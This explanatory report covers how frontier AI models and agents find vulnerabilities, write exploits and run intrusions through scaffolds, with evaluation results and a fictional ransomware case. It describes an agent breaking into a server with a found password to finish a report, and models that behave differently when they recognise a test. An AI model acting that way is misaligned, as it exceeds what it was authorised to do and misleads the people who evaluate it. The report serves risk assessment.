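# How frontier AI models could contribute to significant cyberattacks

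## How a cyberattack unfolds and where an AI model can take part

A cyberattack is an attempt to read, alter, disable or destroy data or computer systems without their owner's permission. Criminals attack for money, states for intelligence or sabotage, and activists for a cause. A large attack requires knowledge of software weaknesses, tools to exploit them, and the persistence to continue for days or weeks. Until recently, people had to supply all three. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, can now supply some of each. How much that matters depends largely on the part of the attack.

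### Flaws, exploits and passwords

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. An *exploit* is the code or sequence of actions that uses the flaw. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers start using before a fix exists, so the maker has had zero days to repair it. An *n-day* is a vulnerability that is already public or that the maker has already patched, but that remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. A *credential* is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, a digital key or the token that a website leaves in a browser after login. An attacker with a valid credential may not need an exploit.

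### One intrusion from start to finish

Marlow Freight is a fictional haulage company with 300 staff, a dispatch system that routes its lorries, and contracts that include hospital deliveries. A criminal group wants a ransom from it.

The group starts with **reconnaissance**. Marlow's website lists its managers, and its job adverts mention the software the company runs. The group also scans Marlow's internet addresses and finds a remote-access gateway, the device the depots use to log in to head office.

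The group gets its **initial access** through the gateway. The gateway's maker issued a patch for a serious flaw six weeks ago, but Marlow's one overworked administrator has not installed it yet, and an exploit is already in circulation. If the gateway had been up to date, the group could have bought a dispatcher's password from a dealer in stolen logins, or called the help desk and posed as a dispatcher who had lost his phone.

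The intruders now control a minor account with few rights. They look around and find an administrator's password saved in a file. They use it to gain higher permissions, which is called **privilege escalation**. In this case it requires no second flaw.

The gateway holds nothing worth a ransom, so the intruders map the internal network and use the administrator's password to move from one machine to the next, to the file server, the dispatch server and finally the backups. During this **lateral movement**, they also carry out **collection**, gathering contracts, payroll data and customer records and copying them to a machine of their own. In the last stage, the **effect**, they delete the backups and encrypt the dispatch system, which stops the lorries, and leave a note demanding payment.

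**Evasion** continues throughout the attack. The group works at night, uses the same administrative tools as Marlow's staff and switches off the logs on the servers it enters. A single alert that somebody reads in time can stop the rest of the attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days. For espionage, and for North Korean workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days.

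Marlow's attackers did everything themselves, but criminal groups often divide the work. One group breaks in and passes the access to another, which carries out the extortion. According to Kutscher, the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An attacker who is weak at one stage can often pay someone else to do it, so an AI model that helps with that stage is an alternative to services already on sale.

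### Why an old flaw or a stolen password is often enough

Marlow's story is deliberately ordinary. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common known way in, at 31% of breaches excluding staff errors and misuse. Credential abuse accounted for 13%. This lead is new and partly reflects a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. Security Point Break (2026) points out that Verizon moved pretexting (the invented story on the telephone) into its own category, which explains part of the fall in credential abuse.

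The 13% also covers only initial entry, and attackers often use passwords after they are inside. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports from the same data that credential abuse appeared somewhere in the chain in 39% of breaches, and that 83% of privilege escalation incidents exploited no vulnerability.

Known flaws stay open because organisations are slow to fix them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which gives defenders a clear list of what to fix first. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before.

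Some evidence points the other way. Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came on average a week before the patch, when prompt updating could not have helped. But a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can greatly lower a mean like this. Kutscher himself still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures", and does not count 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

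An AI model could matter without inventing a new kind of attack, by turning fresh patches into exploits faster than firms install them or by trying old methods on more targets. The record up to early 2026 roughly fits this. In February, the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that AI had mainly accelerated or scaled existing methods, but warned that better detection could also explain some of the rise in recorded attacks. All of these figures predate the models of spring 2026 and serve as a baseline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the vulnerability data also predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so AI is a poor explanation for the 31%.

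### A shared vocabulary: MITRE ATT&CK

Most security teams compare intrusions using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that MITRE (2026) describes as grounded in real-world observation. MITRE, which produces the catalogue, is an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. A *tactic* is the reason for an action, such as obtaining a password, and a *technique* is a way of doing it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks, and its new entries include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

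The tactics fit the stages of the Marlow intrusion as follows, with the aims condensed from the definitions that MITRE gives.

| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance; Resource Development | Gather information about the target and set up the means to attack it |
| Initial access | Initial Access; Execution; Persistence | Get into the network, run malicious code there and keep the foothold |
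| Privilege escalation | Privilege Escalation; Credential Access | Gain higher permissions; steal account names and passwords |
| Lateral movement | Discovery; Lateral Movement; Command and Control | Understand the network, move through it and direct the compromised machines |
| Collection | Collection; Exfiltration | Gather the data of interest and steal it |
| Effect | Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |
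| Evasion (throughout) | Stealth; Defense Impairment | Look like normal activity; break the tools that defenders rely on |

Evasion has two tactics because MITRE split the older "Defense Evasion" tactic in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Avoiding detection and disabling defenses are different skills, and a model might be good at only one. The rows are ordered for convenience, but real intruders skip stages, return to them and run several at once.

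Researchers can also use the catalogue to count what attackers ask AI for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified a year of Anthropic's investigations by ATT&CK technique and contributed some of the results to Verizon's report. In that report, the median attacker had researched or used AI help with 15 documented techniques, and a few had done so with 40 or 50. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. The help therefore covered a wide range of techniques but rarely novel ones, and these counts don't show whether it affected the outcome.

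### Models, agents and scaffolds

A *language model* is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, it can only take in and produce text, so it can explain the flaw in Marlow's gateway or draft an exploit for it, but it cannot access the gateway.

To carry out actions, a model needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools (such as a command line or a web browser), a memory and a working loop. A model that uses a scaffold to repeatedly choose actions, carry them out and read the results is an *agent*. The same model can supply information in a chat window and carry out tasks inside a scaffold, so a claim about what "the model" can do means little unless we know what software it was running in. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the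 move from chat interfaces to agents that plan and use tools as one reason the Shanghai AI Laboratory had to redo its risk assessment.

### Three pathways to an attack

In an **assisted attack**, a person decides what to do at each step and a model helps. Marlow's intruders might ask it to explain the patch, fix a failing script or write what to say when they phone the help desk. The benefit is usually called *uplift*, the difference that AI access makes to an attacker's chance of success, speed or cost.

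In a **delegated attack**, a person names the target and the goal, and an agent does the rest. Liu and colleagues call this the "autonomy" pathway and call assisted attacks the "uplift" pathway. The two differ mostly in scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, observes that human operators' expertise and working hours limit an assisted attack, whereas a fully autonomous system could work on many targets at once without stopping.

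An **unsanctioned attack** has no human attacker behind it. Suppose one of Marlow's customers tells an agent to produce a complete report on late deliveries. Some of the data is on Marlow's server, behind a login the agent has no permission to use. The agent comes across a password, logs in and finishes the report. Nobody wanted an intrusion, but the agent broke in because that helped with the task. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several developers' safety frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards that arise from a model's cyber capabilities, and the second category could include a case like this.

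The boundaries between the pathways are blurred. If a criminal approves every tenth step of an agent's work, the case falls somewhere between assistance and delegation, and it helps to ask whether the criminal or the agent chose the critical step. Whether an attack is unsanctioned depends on what the operator authorised, and operators can be vague. If a security tester tells an agent to probe "the company's systems" and the agent continues into a supplier's, the tester ordered an attack, but not the one on the supplier.

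### Capability, propensity and opportunity

*Capability* is whether a model can carry out an attack or a stage of one. *Propensity* is whether it would, given its instructions and circumstances. *Opportunity* is whether it has the necessary access, such as tools, a network connection, credentials and a reachable target. An attack by an agent requires all three, and evidence about one reveals little about the others. For example, a test in a sealed network may show that an agent can take over a server, but not whether it would do so without being asked or whether anyone would ever connect it to a valuable server.

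How much each factor matters depends on the pathway. In assisted and delegated attacks, a human brings the intention, so the model's propensity matters only in whether it refuses. Even refusal may not stop attackers, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they can run a capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) on their own machines, outside all oversight. In an unsanctioned attack, nobody supplies the intention, so much more of the risk depends on the model's propensity.

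Capability and propensity are both hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that tests can overstate capability if the answers were in the model's training data, and understate it if testers did not draw out the model's full ability. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This is a particular problem for measuring propensity, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

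Researchers sometimes measure a model's capability and call it uplift, the help a model gives a human attacker. Liu and colleagues assess uplift with capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking exercises solved by retrieving a hidden string, but their agents attempted the tasks with no human attacker to help. The results are evidence of capability, and they bear on uplift only if we assume that a person could get the same performance out of the model and could not have done as well without it.

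### What makes an attack significant

US Presidential Policy Directive 41, of July 2016, defines a significant cyber incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Alongside it, federal agencies adopted a severity scale from 0 to 5, on which incidents at level 3 or above count as significant. Level 5 is for an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government, or lives. People can disagree about what counts as "demonstrable" harm, but the scale rightly ranks incidents by their consequences.

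AI developers mostly measure something else. The Frontier Model Forum has collected its members' thresholds for severe cyber risk, and most describe what a model can do:

- OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that, without human intervention, finds and builds working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model that devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone also qualifies.
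- Anthropic's wording concerns the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks.
- Microsoft's "High" level asks whether a model gives people of low to medium skill meaningful uplift towards highly disruptive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Meta comes closer to outcomes, with the automated end-to-end compromise of a fully patched corporate network and, separately, widespread economic damage through scams.

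Firms revise these texts, and the Forum itself concedes that nobody has settled how much uplift is "significant" or what a well-protected target is.

The two kinds of definition can lead to opposite conclusions. A model could pass OpenAI's Critical threshold in a laboratory and never harm anyone. A level 3 incident could happen because a mediocre model helped a criminal through an unpatched gateway, if the organisation that owned it was important enough. It therefore makes sense to use the developers' thresholds to measure capability, and to call an attack significant only if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to public safety, national security, the economy or the other interests on the official list. By that standard, the ransom attack on Marlow Freight is not significant, because the harm is limited to one company. The same intrusion would be significant if the stranded lorries were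 carrying dialysis supplies and the hospitals had only two days' stock.

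## Finding vulnerabilities and turning them into working exploits

The criminals who broke into Marlow Freight used an exploit that somebody else had written, for a flaw that somebody else had found. Both jobs traditionally required specialists, and the shortage of specialists has protected a lot of badly written software. In 2026 frontier models began to do both jobs on real products, sometimes with no human help after the first instruction. The models are much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them in well-defended systems, and much of the evidence for their successes comes from the companies that sell the models.

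### From source code to a confirmed flaw

Suppose Marlow's gateway accepts messages that begin with their length, and the programmer assumed that this length would always be correct. If an outsider sends a short message labeled as a long one, the gateway reads past the end of the message into memory that holds something else, perhaps another user's password. Many vulnerabilities have this form, where code relies on an assumption that an attacker can make false.

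A model looks for such places roughly as a human researcher does. It reads the source code, guesses where an assumption could fail, and runs the program on an input designed to break that assumption. If nothing goes wrong, perhaps because another part of the program had already checked the length, the model revises the guess or drops it. If the program malfunctions, the model writes a report and attaches the input. Running the program matters a great deal because language models easily produce plausible guesses that are wrong.

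Anthropic used this method with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up. An agent works in a sealed environment with the program and its source code, and its instructions amount to a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. Separate agents then examine different files, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent checks whether each reported flaw is real and important, which filters out flaws that are technically valid but affect almost nobody.

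Most of these attempts find nothing important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine running it over the network. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

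### What fuzzers and static analysers miss

A *fuzzer* feeds a program millions of random inputs and records the ones that make it crash. It can be used without understanding the program, and it raises few false alarms because a crash is easy to recognise. However, it tends to miss flaws that appear only under conditions random input almost never creates. FFmpeg, a library that many video services depend on, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw there that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. The flaw appears only when a single video frame contains far more pieces than any real frame would. Carlini and colleagues rate it as minor and doubt that anyone could easily exploit it.

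A *static analyser* examines code without running it and compares it with a set of rules, for example that a program must check a length before using it. It can examine every line, but it detects only the flaws its rules cover. It also tends to report problems that could never occur when the program runs.

Both kinds of tool struggle with logic errors. Suppose Marlow's customer website shows any invoice to any logged-in user without checking whose it is. A customer changes the invoice number in the address bar and reads a competitor's prices. The program runs exactly as written, without crashing or misusing its memory. Recognising the flaw requires knowing that customers should see only their own invoices, which a model can often infer from the names in the code, the comments and the documentation. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found ways to log in without a password or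 a second factor, and ways for outsiders to make themselves administrators.

Logic errors are also harder to confirm than memory errors. An automatic checker can separate real memory errors from false reports almost perfectly, and when Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, all of them were real. No such checker exists for logic errors, so somebody has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

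Keeping source code secret protects software less than it used to. Anthropic had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, search it for flaws and check those flaws against the original programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for a related skill on SRE-Bench, a test with 262 compiled programs that OpenAI describes as free of contamination. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, met all the objectives for 99.2% of the programs within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

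### Why a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

When the maker of Marlow's gateway fixes the length flaw, it adds a line of code that checks the stated length against the real one. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can find that line and see what was missing. With open-source software, the change is public, often with a note explaining it. The attacker no longer has to search the whole program, and the owner's main protection is the time it takes to turn the patch into an exploit.

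Anthropic tested how much of that time a model can save. It gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory flaws reported in 2024 and 2025 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for each, tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user administrator privileges. More than half of the attempts succeeded. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

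The model may have recalled some of this, since Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. The two exploits they describe in detail also need a permission that is switched off on most hardened machines. Even so, the result is bad news for Marlow's overworked administrator, because the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fully fix a flaw that attackers were already using.

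### Discovery, proof and a reliable exploit

People often say that a model "found a bug" when they mean one of three achievements. **Discovery** means noticing that the gateway never checks the length. **Proof of exploitability** means showing that an attacker can benefit from the flaw, such as by reading some protected memory. A **reliable exploit** does what the attacker wants nearly every time on ordinary machines with their defences switched on.

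Operating systems and browsers are designed to make the last of these hard. They load programs at random places in memory, stop data from running as code and confine web pages to a *sandbox*, a compartment with very few permissions. One flaw usually gives the attacker a limited ability, called a *primitive*, such as reading a piece of memory or changing one value. The attacker may need to combine primitives from several flaws to take over the machine.

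Writing the exploit is usually the hardest step, and it is where Mythos Preview differed most from its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in Firefox, but when Anthropic asked it to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other protections, so these were not complete takeovers of a browser. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned by the model's ability to build primitives and join them into complete attack chains.

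In the same work, many flaws never became working exploits. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity and took full control of ten targets. In the Linux kernel, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them because other defences blocked it. It did build nearly a dozen working exploit chains for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine.

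It is also hard to tell from reading the code whether a flaw is exploitable. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed, because a standard defence should have blocked it. The defence did not cover that part of the code. With no human involvement after the initial request, the model wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the server. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

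Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences that only make exploitation tedious will lose much of their value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly, while hard barriers will remain useful. This seems right, although it is often difficult to tell which kind a defence is until someone gets past it.

### How sudden was the change?

Automated systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software before Mythos Preview. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) reports that in summer 2024 a system from a DARPA challenge found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In spring 2025, Berkeley researchers used the leading models of the time to find 15 zero-days in open-source projects. That August, Google announced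 the first 20 or so vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep, its bug-hunting agent. These figures count only successes, so they give little indication of how many attempts failed.

Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the new models were in line with the trend and should not have surprised anyone. Part of his evidence was researchers' forecast of an 87% score in early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software engineering. The leading models at the start of the year scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%.

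That is reasonable evidence about programming, and the record of vulnerability discoveries also fits a steady rise. Exploit writing seems to have improved less smoothly. One model produced two working Firefox exploits, and its successor produced 181. There was a similar jump in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the security lab Irregular, where success on the lab's hardest private tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn, partly because the software around the models had also improved. Defenders therefore have to worry about particular skills becoming useful within a few months, even when the general trend is steady.

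### What happened to Mythos Preview's findings

In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of serious flaws. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, which made the claims almost impossible to check at the time.

The first substantial figures came on 22 May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with the following results.

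| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---:|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by human reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers (some unreviewed) | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessment, and Anthropic did a small part. They found that 90.6% of the reports they examined described real flaws, which is strong evidence that the model does not mostly invent its findings. But only 62.4% described flaws that were both real and as serious as claimed. Anthropic applied that rate to the whole batch and estimated nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the reviewed reports were typical, and they may not have been, since Anthropic says it sends the most severe findings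 to reviewers.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had already given three explanations for the low patch count in its report: most of the usual 90-day period for private repair had not yet passed, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were so overloaded that a few had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had also published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports so that it can later prove it held those files in April, though Carlini and colleagues admit that a fingerprint doesn't show whether the contents are any good.

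By late summer, the first explanation was becoming less convincing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. Anthropic by then claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched. Garrity writes for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the mismatch appears in Anthropic's published numbers.

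Garrity questions Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings are real, because more findings had been withdrawn than fixed. But 2,096 reported findings were still waiting for a confirmed fix. Rejecting a false report can take much less time than repairing a real flaw, so the early outcomes could easily make the findings look worse than they are.

Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but the gap is large. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who received five vulnerability reports and concluded that one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false.

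The most persuasive confirmation comes from organisations that spent their own time fixing the bugs that models found. With Mythos Preview's help, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and considered 400 of them serious. Both companies' figures appear in Anthropic's report, but if the findings had been false, the companies would have had little to fix.

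XBOW, which builds automated penetration-testing software (tools that attack a system with its owner's permission), tested the model on its benchmark of web exploits. Anthropic quotes XBOW as calling the model a "significant step up over all existing models". The quotation doesn't include a score, so it is evidence that the model is better but gives little indication of how much.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

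OpenAI tested whether a model can break hardened software entirely by itself, a narrower question than the one Anthropic's mass scan addressed. In AI-assisted research, a human expert usually suggests where to look and steers the model away from dead ends. In this test, OpenAI's experts only supervised GPT-6 Astra for safety and checked its results. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and builds, ordinary research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents at once.

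Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and within 12 hours had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It took 29 hours to build an exploit chain that escaped a browser's sandbox. OpenAI's experts then noticed that the test version of the browser lacked some of the released version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the released version, which took another 12 hours.

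These results are serious if the account is accurate, and OpenAI cites its evaluations in concluding that Astra has reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Outsiders cannot yet check the results because OpenAI is withholding the product names while the makers prepare fixes. OpenAI reports successes on two targets but gives no overall success rate, so it is unclear how often a comparable attempt would fail. OpenAI's accounts are also slightly inconsistent, since the system card describes an operating-system exploit that used one vulnerability, while a separate announcement describes several vulnerabilities combined into a chain.

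OpenAI launched *GPT-6 Astra* with an advertised score of 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the benchmark supplies the flaw and its patch, so a perfect score does not show that a model can find a flaw in any browser and break in. Memory may also have raised the score. OpenAI describes one task in which Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from training.

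OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. On another internal test, with 22 software components whose flaws were almost all unknown, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one.

ExploitGym is harder to pass through memorization or luck because it has 869 challenges and a model gets credit only if it runs its own code on the target through the intended flaw. OpenAI reports that Astra solved more challenges than Sol and was more efficient with the text it generated. The models were given a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, so the improvement is in writing exploits rather than finding flaws.

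### FrontierCyber: real systems with no planted flaws

A model can score well on a benchmark of known flaws by remembering them, while searches for new flaws are hard to repeat or compare across models. Irregular designed *FrontierCyber* to avoid both problems. Each challenge gives an agent a real phone, router, database or program to attack and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Nobody has planted a flaw or told the agent where to look. The system reveals a hidden string only if the agent reaches the goal, so success does not depend on anyone's opinion of a bug report.

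FrontierCyber gives full credit only for an attack that works on the system as configured. A count of vulnerabilities may include flaws that can't be exploited there, because the deployed product never runs the affected code or an attacker's input can't reach it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that let it run its own code on the server. It also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the test ran with the sandbox off, and a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

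| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions that Irregular has to make before any model attempts the challenges. The predictions below the Elite level seem rather weak, because Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The increase from 34 to 86 does not depend on these labels. Irregular ran both models on the same version of the benchmark, which matters because a challenge can become easier once somebody publishes a flaw.

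Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reported two in its own laboratory. Both reports could be true. OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of subordinate agents, while Irregular ran its tests without the public internet, and the two may define "hardened" differently. I think Astra can sometimes defeat strong defences when given generous resources, but no outside tester has yet reproduced this.

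The latest outside evidence is *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). With safeguards switched off, both models attacked a simulated company network in which the testers had not planted a route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while Sol never succeeded. AISI saw the Astra models form and test their own hypotheses, much as they do when searching source code. A setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no passwords. A route through a network can rely on poor configuration as well as software flaws, so the result is better evidence that the models can find a route nobody planted than that they can write exploits.

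## What tools and software around the model add

If a model writes a correct exploit for the gateway at Marlow Freight, somebody still has to run it against the right machine, work out why it fails the first time, and keep the access long enough to reach something valuable. A model with detailed knowledge of a flaw can still get these steps wrong. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a command line in a simulated company network. In one run, it tried to exploit the Apache Struts flaw behind the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, but its exploit contained errors and failed. Depending on the model and the network, 6% to 41% of the relevant steps had wrong commands.

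Getting into a network is only the first stage of an attack. In the simulated networks of *RangeFactory* (2026), where each compromised machine leads to the next, 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that exploited the first flaw never completed the route.

### The agent loop

An agent handles failure by acting, reading the result and acting again. If the criminals used one against Marlow, the loop would run roughly as follows.

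1. The criminals give the agent a goal, such as copying the customer records.
2. The scaffold shows the model its current observations, perhaps a list of the machines it has found so far.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes a request for it, such as a scan of the dispatch server.
4. The scaffold executes the request on a real computer.
5. The result comes back as text, which may be a list of services or an error message.
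6. The model or the scaffold updates the notes, for example by recording which password works on which machine, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of budget. Some scaffolds add a check before the notes change. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had a second instance of the model use the logs to check whether each step had worked. Without this check, if the notes wrongly record that the agent has an administrator's password, the planner can waste the rest of the run on that mistake.

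With a chatbot, a person has to do the work from step 4 onwards. One of Marlow's attackers would copy each command, run it, decide which part of the output matters and paste that back. This is slow and requires some skill. PentestGPT, an assistant from 2023, works this way, so Singer and colleagues typed in its suggestions by hand. In one run it found a web server and suggested finding vulnerabilities next, but not how to find them. A beginner would have been stuck at that point, although an expert could have carried on.

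### What each part of a scaffold makes up for

**Terminal access** lets the model test its guesses, but the model still has to work out what to try. When Anthropic gave its older Claude Sonnet 3.5 a command line and standard hacking tools, the model searched its own machine for passwords, concluded that the environment was too restricted and gave up without ever scanning the network it was supposed to attack.

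**Existing security tools** can make up for a model's unreliable commands. Incalmo, a toolkit by Singer and colleagues, lets the model give general instructions such as "scan this network" or "move to that server". Ordinary programs without a language model then look up a suitable exploit in a library and run it. Many security tools are free to download, and the attackers behind the GTG-1002 campaign relied mostly on open-source ones.

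**Memory** is necessary because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. Long attacks fill this window with useless output. One of Sonnet 4's runs produced 54,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 108 commands, and a single command contributed more than 30,000 characters of file paths. The model can easily lose track of a password it found early on. One remedy is *compaction*, in which the scaffold replaces older history with a summary. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) did this whenever the history filled 90% of the window. Incalmo instead keeps a database of machines, flaws and passwords outside the window, which the model can query. It also has a separate service that works out possible routes through the network.

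**Dividing the work** among several agents helps when a lone agent would explore too few ideas, but the benefit depends on how the agents are organized. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports 600 trials on 20 deliberately vulnerable programs, with the same prompts, tools and budget per run. A single agent found and proved the flaw in 50.8% of its runs. Three agents working separately succeeded in 64.2%, but they cost about three times as much in total, so some of the improvement probably came from having more attempts. A central planner directing specialists succeeded in only 36.7%, because the specialists tested only the planner's first guess. Access to the source code made a bigger difference than any of these arrangements, raising success from 32.7% to 67.0%.

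Another agent can also check the first one's claims. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this checking stage. The improvement came from a second model that assessed the findings. The fixed rules coded around it mainly enforced limits and kept an audit trail.

**Reference material in the prompt** gives the model a plan and facts about the target. Mamun and colleagues compared three ways of running an agent that already had a foothold in a simulated Windows network: with full autonomy, with a plan it wrote itself, and with a plan from a human expert. In their preliminary findings, the expert's plan worked best, but the agent still failed often under all three. It issued faulty commands and lost track of passwords, and the environment was unstable. Good instructions help a model decide what to do next, but they are less useful if the model can't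 carry out that step reliably.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The clearest measurement of what a scaffold can add comes from tests of one called Incalmo. Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and ran Sonnet 4 in each five times, for up to 75 minutes per attempt. With a command line and a prompt that an expert helped write, the model captured at least one important machine or data set in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, it did so in 37. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

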